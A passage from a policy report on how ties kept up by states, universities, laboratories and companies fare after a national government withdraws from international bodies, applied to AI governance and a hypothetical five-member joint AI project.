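| International Council for the Exploration of the Sea | 1919 | 1971 | 52 |

The median absence is 14 years. American fusion physicists had to keep up their ties for about five years and British researchers for three, so neither case is much evidence of how well ties last through a more typical absence. Much of a laboratory's staff changes in 14 years, and few foundations plan that far ahead.

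Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute returns mainly to changes in a country's politics or in the organisation. South Africa rejoined the UN's food and migration agencies in the 1990s, after apartheid ended. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2003 because the agency had cut its budget and reformed its hiring, and because the Bush administration wanted international support for the Iraq war. It returned a second time in 2023, partly to stop China from gaining influence there. None of these explanations involves scientists or cities that had kept participating after their government withdrew.

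About half of the countries that leave come back, so a country's return after its universities or states kept up their ties is weak evidence that the ties helped. Showing that they did would take many such cases and a return rate clearly above half. Suspended countries return more often, at almost 80 per cent. Most suspension decisions state what the country has to do to get back in, which may help, although many of these countries never wanted to leave.

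### The cost to reputation

A country that leaves also has to deal with partners who trust it less. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, 2023) used all the multilateral treaties in the UN's records to compare how often other countries ratified treaties with a state before and after it withdrew from one. After the withdrawal, the treaty's remaining members ratified 7 to 8 per cent fewer treaties with the state that had left, while countries outside the treaty did not change their behaviour. The effect was larger for withdrawals that attracted a lot of public attention.

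Investors also react to withdrawal, according to *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025). Countries that withdraw get worse political risk ratings and are less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The material losses from leaving economic organisations are limited on average, partly because countries tend to leave when they have alternatives.

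Schmidt's results are the best indirect evidence that keeping up participation could help. The damage from an exit was more likely to spread to other kinds of treaty when the exit had done more harm to the remaining members. If foundations and states reduce that harm, the other members should have less reason to be wary of the country elsewhere. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The benefit would also be modest, since 7 or 8 per cent fewer ratifications is a noticeable but not disastrous loss.

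### Does carrying on make leaving more likely?

The main objection to carrying on is that it makes withdrawal cheaper, and so encourages it. It depends on four claims:

1. Carrying on reduces the harm that an exit does.
2. The government expects others to carry on.
3. The harm they prevent would otherwise have helped to keep the government in.
4. The extra exits do more damage than carrying on prevents.

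Anyone who defends continued participation has to accept at least part of the first claim. The second claim was doubtful in 2017, when the governors organised only after Trump had announced the exit, but it was clearly true by 2025.

Most of the disagreement is about the third claim, and the answer depends on why the government is leaving.

| Reason for leaving | Example | Effect of substitutes on the temptation to leave |
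|---|---|---|
| To save money | The UK and Erasmus+ | Increases it |
| To win concessions | The US threat to leave the Universal Postal Union | Reduces it |
| To end a policy it dislikes | The US and the Paris Agreement | Little effect, or reduces it |

The objection is strongest when a government withdraws to save money. Canada left several organisations in the early 2010s after an austerity budget, and the Seychelles left southern Africa's regional bloc in 2003 over a contribution of $550,000 a year. A finance minister in that position would welcome a foundation or a province taking over the payments. British ministers could point to the Turing Scheme when they gave up Erasmus+, which probably made the decision easier to defend.

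Ties kept up after a withdrawal can make it harder for a government to win the concessions that would bring it back. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that two-thirds of withdrawals are attempts to negotiate change. Trump announced in 2018 that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail, and cancelled the exit after winning lower costs. A threat like this works because the remaining members would suffer if the country left. If they expect its states, companies and donors to fill the gap, they have less reason to make concessions.

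A government that wants to end a policy gains nothing when others continue it. The Trump administration has sued states over their climate laws, which suggests that it sees those laws as an obstacle rather than as a way to soften the effects of withdrawal. Such a government may still find it convenient that the UN climate secretariat keeps running, but the secretariat's budget matters little compared with climate policy as a whole.

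Governments notice the costs of leaving that fall on their own country much more than those that fall on others. By some calculations they carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave, and costs are presumably one reason. Brexit appears to have made other Europeans less keen to leave the EU, because they saw how difficult it was for the UK. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also cite research that accommodating a country that leaves makes further exits more attractive. Defenders of carrying on therefore go too far when they reply, as they often do, that governments that leave seldom think about such costs at all. The reply has some support, because the main predictors of withdrawal are that a country's preferences have moved away from those of other members and that its power is declining, and neither has anything to do with substitutes.

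The choice of which ties to keep up matters because some replacements can reduce domestic pressure on the government to stay in. When a state cuts emissions, it mostly spares the rest of the world some harm, and that harm was never going to keep a hostile president in the Paris Agreement. But a national replacement for a student exchange spares the country's own voters a loss, and their complaints might have kept the government in.

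The fourth claim is a matter of arithmetic. The limit given earlier was 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of the harm that carrying on offsets. If carrying on also shortens the time until the country performs as before by a share *t*, and the harm is proportional to that time, the limit rises to 1/((1 − *s*)(1 − *t*)). If both shares are a tenth, the limit is about 1.23, so carrying on is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of an exit from, say, 40 per cent to more than 49. Nobody knows the real numbers, but it is hard to believe that the governors' promises affected Trump that much. A rise of that size seems quite possible for an exit over money.

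### Does local action weaken support for national policy?

Local action may also lead voters and politicians to conclude that national policy is unnecessary. Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2017 the political scientist Seth Werfel published survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. Those who first had to list the ways they saved energy at home were less likely to support a carbon tax. The effect was larger for people who had done more to save energy.

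A state's climate law is rather different from saving electricity at home, and the evidence about governments looks more encouraging. In 2009 the Obama administration announced national limits on greenhouse gases from cars that largely followed California's, and it adopted them the next year. Carmakers preferred one national rule to different rules in different states, so California's action created pressure for a federal rule. Liliana Andonova, Thomas Hale and Charles Roger found in 2017 that cities and companies joined international climate schemes more often in countries with stronger national policies. This correlation may only mean that the same voters want both, but we would not expect it if local action usually replaced national action.

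Where companies have to deal with several sets of rules, local action therefore seems more likely to encourage national policy than to replace it. The risk that it will replace national policy is greater where local action mainly reassures the public.

### After a second exit

Repeated exits make all of this harder. The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and stayed less than five years each time. It stayed in UNESCO for 15 years after its first return, but its second will have lasted less than four when it leaves again on 31 December 2026. A foreign government planning a ten-year project with the United States can see that the next election may end it.

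The Loop's *US withdrawal from major environmental international organisations weakens its credibility* argues that the latest exits also put at risk data that other countries depend on, such as American satellite records of forest cover. A country that loses access to data it relied on will probably build its own source, and it may not go back to the American one after the United States returns.

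Partners can doubt a country's commitment even if it has not withdrawn a second time. The EU's next research programme starts in 2028. The UK has set aside money to join but has no agreement yet. The Russell Group's members reported in 2025 that this uncertainty was already making other Europeans cautious about complex partnerships with them. In June 2026 British and German universities urged EU leaders to keep the programme open to all "trusted partners", according to Times Higher Education's *New Horizon Europe rules could ‘weaken collaboration with UK’* (2026).

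After a national government withdraws, ties outside it become more valuable, because foreign partners can deal with a university or a state that has kept its commitments through several changes of government. These ties cannot restore confidence in the national government's own commitments, which probably requires a long period of membership under both parties.

An organisation can, however, choose to give past participation some legal weight. Science Europe's *FP10 Position on Novel Association* proposes a faster route into the next EU programme for closely associated countries, with sustained participation in earlier programmes as one criterion. If the EU adopted this proposal, the work that British groups kept up during the UK's absence might count towards a quicker return, depending on whether the EU treated those three years as participation.

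## Which ties in AI already run outside national governments

There is no international AI project on the scale of ITER for a country to leave. The closest equivalent to a withdrawal came in February 2026, when the United States declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of advanced AI, after supporting the first a year earlier. American professors still helped write the second report, and American companies commented on the draft.

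US states, laboratories, universities and companies have many ties in AI to foreign governments and researchers. Most have existed only while the federal government supported them or took little interest, so there is much less evidence than in climate policy of how well they would survive if it wanted to end them.

### State laws on the most capable models

States that wanted to stay in the Paris Agreement could at least cut their own emissions. The closest equivalent in AI is regulating the companies that train the most capable models, often called frontier models. Several of the largest of these companies are in California.

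California's frontier AI act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that shows alignment with national and international standards, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The large companies also regularly send the office their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Each violation can cost them up to $1 million.

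New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025. An amendment in March 2026 brought it into line with California's, as IAPP's *The new frontier* explains, though New York gives companies less time to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a law aimed at the largest developers.

These laws cover the companies that a joint AI project would most need, but they give foreign governments very little information. Anyone abroad can read the published frameworks. The incident reports are confidential, and California's act lets state officials share them with other state bodies and the federal government but doesn't mention foreign governments. If a model from San Francisco caused an incident that mattered to Japan, the Japanese government would have to rely on someone choosing to tell it.

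### Federal attempts to override the state laws

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws since before most of them took effect. The table draws on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

| Date | Federal move | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders a task force to sue states over AI laws and threatens some of their broadband grants | In force, but cannot cancel a state law |
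| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not passed one |
| April 2026 | The Justice Department joins a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI act | Colorado replaced the act in May, and the dispute over the rest continues |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a policy statement that state AI laws yield where they conflict with federal regulation | Still a proposal |
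| 19 November 2026 | A sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House, proposes letting stricter state laws stand | Not yet law |

An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot override a state law by itself, and states kept regulating AI after Trump's order against it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later. By June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warnings.

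Colorado did retreat before any court had ruled. Its 2024 act required companies to assess and manage the risk that AI systems would discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department's intervention was the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law, and within weeks Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the change, since industry had long criticised the act and the state had already delayed it. But Colorado's retreat suggests that a state may not be able to hold out for the 9 to 17 months that rulings took in the climate cases.

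The FRONTIER Act matters more for frontier models. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their first draft would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover much of what California and New York now regulate. In November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves her version's chances there, though Trump could veto it.

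A national law could well be better than separate state laws, and it would give foreign governments a single American authority to deal with. But if Congress replaced the state laws and a later administration stopped enforcing the national one, the states would have no power to fill the gap. A national law that set minimum standards and let states exceed them would mostly avoid this problem, although somebody would have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

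### California's memorandum with Denmark

States have also started to include AI in their agreements with foreign governments. On 22 August 2025 California and Denmark signed a memorandum on technology and the green economy. Denmark's foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, called it the most comprehensive agreement his country had made with any American state, according to KQED's *California and Denmark Sign ‘Comprehensive’ Agreement on Climate and Tech*.

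The *Memorandum of Understanding on the Establishment of a Framework for Strategic Cooperation* (2025) between the governments of Denmark and California contains little about AI. The preamble names AI as a shared priority, but the list of areas for cooperation mentions only "emerging technologies", digital policy and cyber resilience. Officials from both sides promise to meet at least once a year. They may also hold workshops, arrange visits and compare their approaches to governing technology.

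The memorandum between California and Denmark runs for five years, transfers no money and creates no legal obligations. Either side can end it by written notice. It also makes clear that neither side's commitments depend on what the other does, so a court is less likely to treat it as a compact that needs Congress's consent. The drawback is that Denmark would have no grounds for complaint if California did nothing.

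Nobody has tested this tie, and a hostile federal government would have little to gain from attacking it.

### Laboratories that build scientific models together

The US Energy Department's laboratories have some of the world's fastest computers and decades of scientific data, so they could contribute a lot to a joint AI project. In November 2023 one of them, Argonne, near Chicago, announced the Trillion Parameter Consortium, a group of laboratories, universities and companies that want to build very large AI models for science. Its founding members included the Japanese research institute RIKEN, supercomputing centres in Spain, Germany and Finland, and chipmakers such as Intel and Nvidia. Members work together on problems like preparing scientific data and testing whether a model's answers are reliable.

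The members bring their own staff and computing time. The Energy Department pays for Argonne's work and has to authorise it. In April 2024 Argonne and RIKEN also signed a memorandum on AI for science. The department and Japan's science ministry widened their supercomputing agreement to include AI at about the same time, so the laboratories had political backing from both governments.

No government has tried to pull its laboratories out. This is unsurprising in the United States, where both recent administrations wanted the laboratories to do more AI work. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use the laboratories' computers and data for AI-driven research.

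The consortium is a lot like the fusion physicists' International Tokamak Physics Activity. It would probably survive an American exit from some other AI project if the US government still valued the science, but not a decision that large scientific models are a security risk. The foreign members could presumably continue without the Americans, since several have their own large computers, but they would lose some of the consortium's most experienced staff.

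### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 asked for a regular scientific review of advanced AI, which is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 29 countries nominated members of the review's advisory panel, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 29 included China and the United Kingdom but not the United States, which had backed the first edition. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, the second, but declined to sign the final version. The government did not publicly explain why.

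This is the best test so far of an unofficial tie in AI, and the tie held up well. Nine of the 33 writers worked at American universities, including Stanford, MIT and Princeton. Companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft. It is hard to see how an American official on the panel would have improved the text.

However, this was an easy test, because the panel gives only technical feedback and the writers have full control over the content. Unlike at the IPCC, there was no round of government approval for the United States to miss. The American government also did not try to stop anyone from taking part.

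The arrangement depends heavily on Britain, whose AI Security Institute runs the secretariat jointly with Mila, a Quebec research institute. If Britain lost interest, a foundation could probably pay for a secretariat, but getting 29 governments to nominate people would be much harder.

In February 2026 the United States voted at the UN against appointing a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Two American professors then joined the panel. Like the report's writers, they can contribute their knowledge but cannot commit their government to anything.

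### American and Chinese researchers

Research ties between the United States and China have weakened without any formal withdrawal. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that AI partnerships between the two countries peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in international collaboration in machine learning between 2020 and 2024 to fewer joint Chinese-American papers.

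Exactly when joint publishing peaked depends on the measure. Stanford's AI Index counted about four times as many joint papers in 2021 as in 2010. The number still grew by 2.1 per cent in 2021, the slowest growth of the period, but joint papers may already have been falling as a share of all AI papers.

Visa restrictions explain part of the decline, as does the legacy of the China Initiative, a programme from the first Trump administration that was meant to catch economic spies but ended up targeting mainly academics of Chinese heritage. Much of the rest seems to be due to caution. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that American researchers worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a public university, whose research anyone can read, admitted to being very careful about contact with Chinese colleagues.

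A dispute over the NeurIPS conference shows how far this caution can go. A foundation in San Diego runs NeurIPS, one of the most important meetings in machine learning. In 2025 Chinese researchers presented more papers there than Americans. On 23 March 2026 the organisers published a handbook for that year's conference that barred institutions under US sanctions and linked to a broad government database. The database included Huawei and dozens of other Chinese companies and institutions, so the rule would have excluded their researchers and anyone who had written a paper with them.

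The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) and the China Computer Federation called for a boycott of NeurIPS and withdrew funding for Chinese scientists who planned to attend. Some Chinese researchers refused to help with reviewing. The organisers reversed the rule after four days. In an apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said the linked tool covered far more restrictions than the conference legally had to follow.

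So the US government hadn't asked for the ban, and the organisers had gone further than the law required, as some European refiners did over Iranian oil. After the mistake was corrected, CAST still refused to count papers at the 2026 conference as achievements when it assesses scientists, and Chinese conference organisers began discussing with CAST how to compete better. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris.

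Unofficial dialogues have been more durable. Senior Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety to discuss the most serious risks. Researchers from China and the United States also helped to write *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work in China and four in the United States. Government representatives also took part and a Singaporean official sat on the committee, so the project was not entirely unofficial.

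These meetings need little money and no controlled technology, so they are hard to stop except by refusing visas. They also produce less than a laboratory partnership. A list of research priorities can help scientists avoid duplicating work, but nobody has to follow it, and there is little evidence that either government has changed policy because of one.

### Testing agreements with Britain

Companies own the most capable models, so their ties may matter more than those of the other groups. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models from American developers since 2024. That year, it and its American government counterpart jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Britain has since signed memoranda covering AI safety and security research, among other subjects, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is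 based in London but has an American owner.

The memoranda are voluntary and create no legal duties. A company decides which model to offer, when, and with how much access. It can release a model despite the testers' concerns, and it can end the arrangement by not offering the next one. Britain's position in November 2026 still relied on voluntary testing. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, but did not announce that they would have to accept it.

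The companies have good reasons to cooperate anyway. They get skilled testers at little cost, and they would rather have a government learn about a problem from them than from the news. American developers kept working with the British institute after the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and gave it a more commercial mission. But the American centre was also working with the British one, so this shows only that the tie can survive a government that has lost enthusiasm for AI safety. We don't know what would happen if Washington asked the companies to stop.

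### The EU's code of practice

The EU has more power over American developers because it can fine them. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The strictest duties apply to models that could pose "systemic" risks, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could do so. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that gives companies one way to show compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

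Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code that summer. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It considered the copyright rules an overreach and thought other parts of the code would harm innovation.

| Commitment | What a company has to do | How it can leave |
|---|---|---|
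| Testing with the UK institute | Give testers whatever access the two sides agree on | Stop offering models |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Write a risk framework, evaluate its models, let outside experts test them in many cases, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Stop following the code, but prove compliance with the AI Act in some other way |
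| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents | Stop supplying the model in the EU |

Refusing to sign therefore has limited benefits for a company. Meta must still comply with the act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

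The code has faced more political pressure than the British agreements. American developers signed it although Vice President JD Vance had attacked European AI regulation earlier in 2025. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules discriminate against American companies. None of the large American signatories publicly withdrew in response.

But Trump's threat was aimed at foreign governments rather than at the companies. An American developer that had to choose between Brussels and Washington would almost certainly obey Washington. It would be in much the same position as the European firms that left Iran, and the US government can also prosecute its managers and control its exports.

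### The official network and the Manchester Compact

Governments work together on testing AI through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 and was its first chair. The network had ten initial members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, described the network's purpose as bringing technical experts together, aligning their methods and avoiding duplicated work. The network cannot require a company to hand over a model or a government to adopt a standard.

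In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The United States lost the lead but remained a member. American officials had already become less visible at some other meetings. Uma Kalkar, who helps to organise international events on AI safety, told Axios (2025) that there had been an American presence at them, but "not necessarily always government presence".

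In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with companies, academics and all 193 member states taking part, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A forum that large is useful for hearing from countries without AI companies, but it is unlikely to agree on detailed rules quickly.

Burnham wants something more specific. On 30 November 2026 he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs next year. It would have four guardrails:

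- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries. Britain has put the compact ahead of its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so if the compact fails in the G20, domestic rules could also be delayed.

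Failure is quite possible. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles. The timetable is also very tight.

If the United States refused to join, its companies could still report incidents to the British institute and accept outside checks, which would deliver much of the second and third guardrails. California's law might also help, because once international standards exist, the state's largest developers would have to address them in their published frameworks. But these arrangements would cover only the companies that agreed or that a state could regulate, and nobody could promise other governments that they would last.

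### Which parts of membership these ties supply

Legal duties in AI are more enforceable than the experience with climate would suggest. No one could penalise the United States for missing its Paris target, whereas a developer that breaks California's act or the EU's can face a large fine. But these laws mostly require developers to disclose and manage risks. They do not require any company to contribute computing power to a common project or share a model's weights.

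American researchers and companies also wrote parts of the International AI Safety Report and took part in consultations on the EU's code, and they probably influenced the wording of both more than most diplomats could have. But they have no vote where governments make the decisions, and they could not accept the Manchester Compact on their country's behalf.

Very little of the money is pooled, so a foundation would not have much to replace. Companies pay for their own staff, the Energy Department pays for its laboratories, and Britain pays for its institute. The latest British budget provides another £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier models, defending against cyberattacks and protecting public services. Training a leading model jointly would require much larger sums, and no existing tie commits anyone to providing them.

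Unofficial ties are strongest where participants contribute practical work. Academics supply expertise, laboratories supply methods and data, and developers let foreign testers examine models that nobody else outside the company has seen. The developers' contribution is the hardest to replace, because a government can hire more scientists but cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's help.

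Anyone can read the published research, but British testers also learn things about American models that the public does not. The American companies keep the weights of their best models and can end the testers' access at any time. Britain would then lose much of its early warning about what the next models can do, and the companies some useful advice.

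## A withdrawal from a joint AI project, worked through

At least one joint AI project exists, although it is small and has not started work. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission and seven EU countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. It has more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, and the countries plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

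A chip running nonstop works 8,760 hours a year, so the countries' contribution amounts to about 11,400 chips, far fewer than a leading AI company uses. One of the founding partners is AMD, an American chipmaker that is already taking part even though its government does not belong to the project.

Other European programmes are larger but less collaborative. Nineteen EU countries are backing an industrial AI scheme worth more than €10 billion (Krempl, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*, 2026), and in July the EU invited bids for seven large computing centres (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in Science|Business, argues that Europe needs a single AI research centre and that the Commission's plans fall far short of that.

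Governments are also discussing looser arrangements. The United States wants to upgrade an AI alliance it leads but has met resistance in Europe (Euronews, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026). In September the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

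### What the main proposals say about leaving

The best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a detailed version. The founders would be EU countries and close partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and work on less sensitive research. The project would cost €30 to 35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

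The blueprint gives more attention to expelling members than to voluntary withdrawal. A member that passed on technology without permission could lose its vote, its access and finally its membership. To guard against voluntary exits, Petropoulos and colleagues mainly propose long funding commitments, citing CERN, whose members commit to pay for at least seven years. They would also let universities and companies from non-member countries join some programmes under strict security rules, so a laboratory could in principle keep taking part after its country had left.

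Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers the model of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes, but important decisions also needed some support from its allies. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

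Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses this history to draft a treaty for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would have nine founding members. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and host half of the computing power. Companies could buy non-voting shares. Members would ban large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them.

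The draft has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave such a treaty unless the other parties agree, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw (quoted in Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). A founder that left might therefore be breaking the law, but this would probably not stop a country with half of the project's chips on its territory.

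The real Intelsat had an exit rule, which JAXA, the Japanese space agency, reproduces. A member could leave on three months' notice. It lost its votes as soon as it gave notice but still owed its share of spending that Intelsat had already authorised. The Republic of China (Taiwan) gave notice under this rule on 10 September 1976 and left on 10 December, according to a United Nations treaty record.

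Under Intelsat's rule, a government could also appoint a company to invest and take part on its behalf, but the company had to leave on the same day the government withdrew. If the United States had withdrawn, its appointed company, COMSAT, would have had to leave too. An AI project that copied this clause would rule out continued participation of the kind American states and universities have attempted elsewhere.

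The right length of notice depends on what the agreement is for. Finke recommends four months for a treaty that limits AI development, shorter than the notice in most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Members of such a treaty must be able to leave quickly if an outsider starts to catch up, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. In a joint project, building times are a reason for longer notice, because the remaining members have to replace the chips they lose. The fastest planned one-gigawatt data centre will take 12 months to build. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

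### A hypothetical project with five members

In this invented case, five countries run a project that trains its own AI models and studies their safety. The project costs $10 billion a year, somewhat less than in the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint. Country A, which has the laws, companies and universities of the United States, pays $4 billion of this, and the other four pay $1.5 billion each. Country A then gives the required one year's notice of withdrawal.

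| Item | Yearly cost | Country A's part |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | $7 billion, to rent 500,000 chips at $14,000 each | Its companies own 300,000 of the chips and keep them in Country A |
| Staff | $1.5 billion, for 3,000 people | 1,200 are its citizens |
| Safety research | $1 billion in grants | Its universities and national laboratories receive $400 million |
| Testing and inspection | $0.5 billion | It makes its companies open all large data centres to inspectors |

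The project encrypts its model weights and splits the key into five parts, one for each member. Any four parts unlock the weights. This follows Forethought's proposal that two-thirds of the founders should have to agree.

### An indifferent government

Suppose first that Country A's government stops paying and taking part but leaves everyone else in the country alone.

**Money.** Even Bloomberg Philanthropies gave the UN climate secretariat only $12 million in 2026. Suppose foundations in Country A give $100 million a year. Its companies might pay another $500 million for early access to results, which is nearly three times what EFAI's private partners have promised per year. Together, these contributions would replace 15 per cent of the missing $4 billion. States could add little, and a state that committed to paying for several years might need Congress's consent.

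**Computing power.** The project would be short of money rather than chips. Its budget would now be $6.6 billion, enough to pay for 330,000 chips if it cut everything by the same proportion. Of these, 130,000 would be in Country A. The companies could keep renting those to the project without anyone's permission, and could easily find other customers for the chips it gave up.

**Model weights.** Nobody in Country A could take over the government's part of the key or its right to use the models. The other four members could still unlock the weights, but only if all four agreed, so each would gain a veto. They should use the notice year to re-encrypt the weights with a new four-part key, any three parts of which would unlock them. A company in Country A could keep a contract to help train the project's models, but it would be very unlikely to hand over the weights of its own best model.

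Suppose that, of the project's 1,200 staff from Country A, 300 are on loan from national laboratories, 500 others work at the project's sites in Country A, and 400 work abroad. The 300 on loan would leave gradually as their travel and work approvals ran out. The other 900 could legally stay, but the project could now afford only 1,980 staff in total, and the remaining members would want to protect their own people's jobs.

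**Safety research.** Universities could continue any research they intended to publish. The foundations' $100 million would cover a quarter of the $400 million that Country A's researchers used to receive. Safety research is probably the best use of foundation money, because $1 million pays for a small research team but rents only 71 chips for a year.

**Inspection** is the hardest loss to replace. The project could write inspection into its contracts for the 130,000 chips, and some developers might volunteer their models for testing, as they already do in Britain. But no company or state could open the rest of the country's data centres to inspectors. A state law that let in foreign inspectors would invite a federal lawsuit under the foreign affairs doctrine. The other members would therefore lose their best way to find out whether anyone in Country A was training a dangerous model.

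### A hostile government

Now suppose that Country A's government sees the project as a rival. It requires a licence to rent chips to the project, send it weights or help it train a model, and it refuses every application. Members of a joint project normally keep their own export controls, as in ITER, so the government could do this on the first day of the notice year, leaving the other members no time to prepare.

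The money from foundations and companies would stop as soon as the government put sanctions on the project. The project would also lose the 300,000 chips in Country A. It would still have $6 billion, enough to rent 300,000 chips at the old price, but only 200,000 would be available.

The shortage would get worse if Country A also stopped selling new chips to the other members. AI chips last about four years on average, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, so the project would lose roughly 50,000 a year and have 100,000 left after two years. The other members might be able to retaliate, because companies in just five places dominate the making of advanced chips: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea (Belfield, 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). If one of the remaining members had an essential supplier, Country A would have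 a good reason to keep selling, whether or not anyone inside Country A tried to protect the project.

A hostile government might also try to seize the weights, which encryption protects better in storage than in use. Forethought proposes giving every founding government access to kill switches for the project's data centres. The switches would let the other members stop Country A from using the project's chips, but would not recover the chips or any copies of the weights already made.

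Such switches could also harm the members that stay. Belfield describes chips that work badly or not at all unless they keep receiving a signed approval. If Country A's companies made the chips and its government controlled the approvals, that government could disable the 200,000 chips abroad.

The 800 staff in Country A would have to stop work. The 400 abroad could stay only if their government let them. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens, including those living in China, from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence. A similar rule would make Country A's citizens choose between leaving their jobs and risking prosecution.

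Open safety research would survive best. A foundation could still pay a university in Country A for work that anyone can read, because the money would never go to the project. But the government could threaten the university's other grants, and some universities would give in.

Inspection inside Country A would end. The remaining members could still insist on testing models its companies wanted to sell to them, as the EU already does to some extent under its AI Act. They would have no such leverage over models the companies kept for their own use or sold only to Country A's government.

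| What Country A supplied | Indifferent government | Hostile government |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion a year | $0.6 billion | Nothing |
| 300,000 chips | 130,000 | None |
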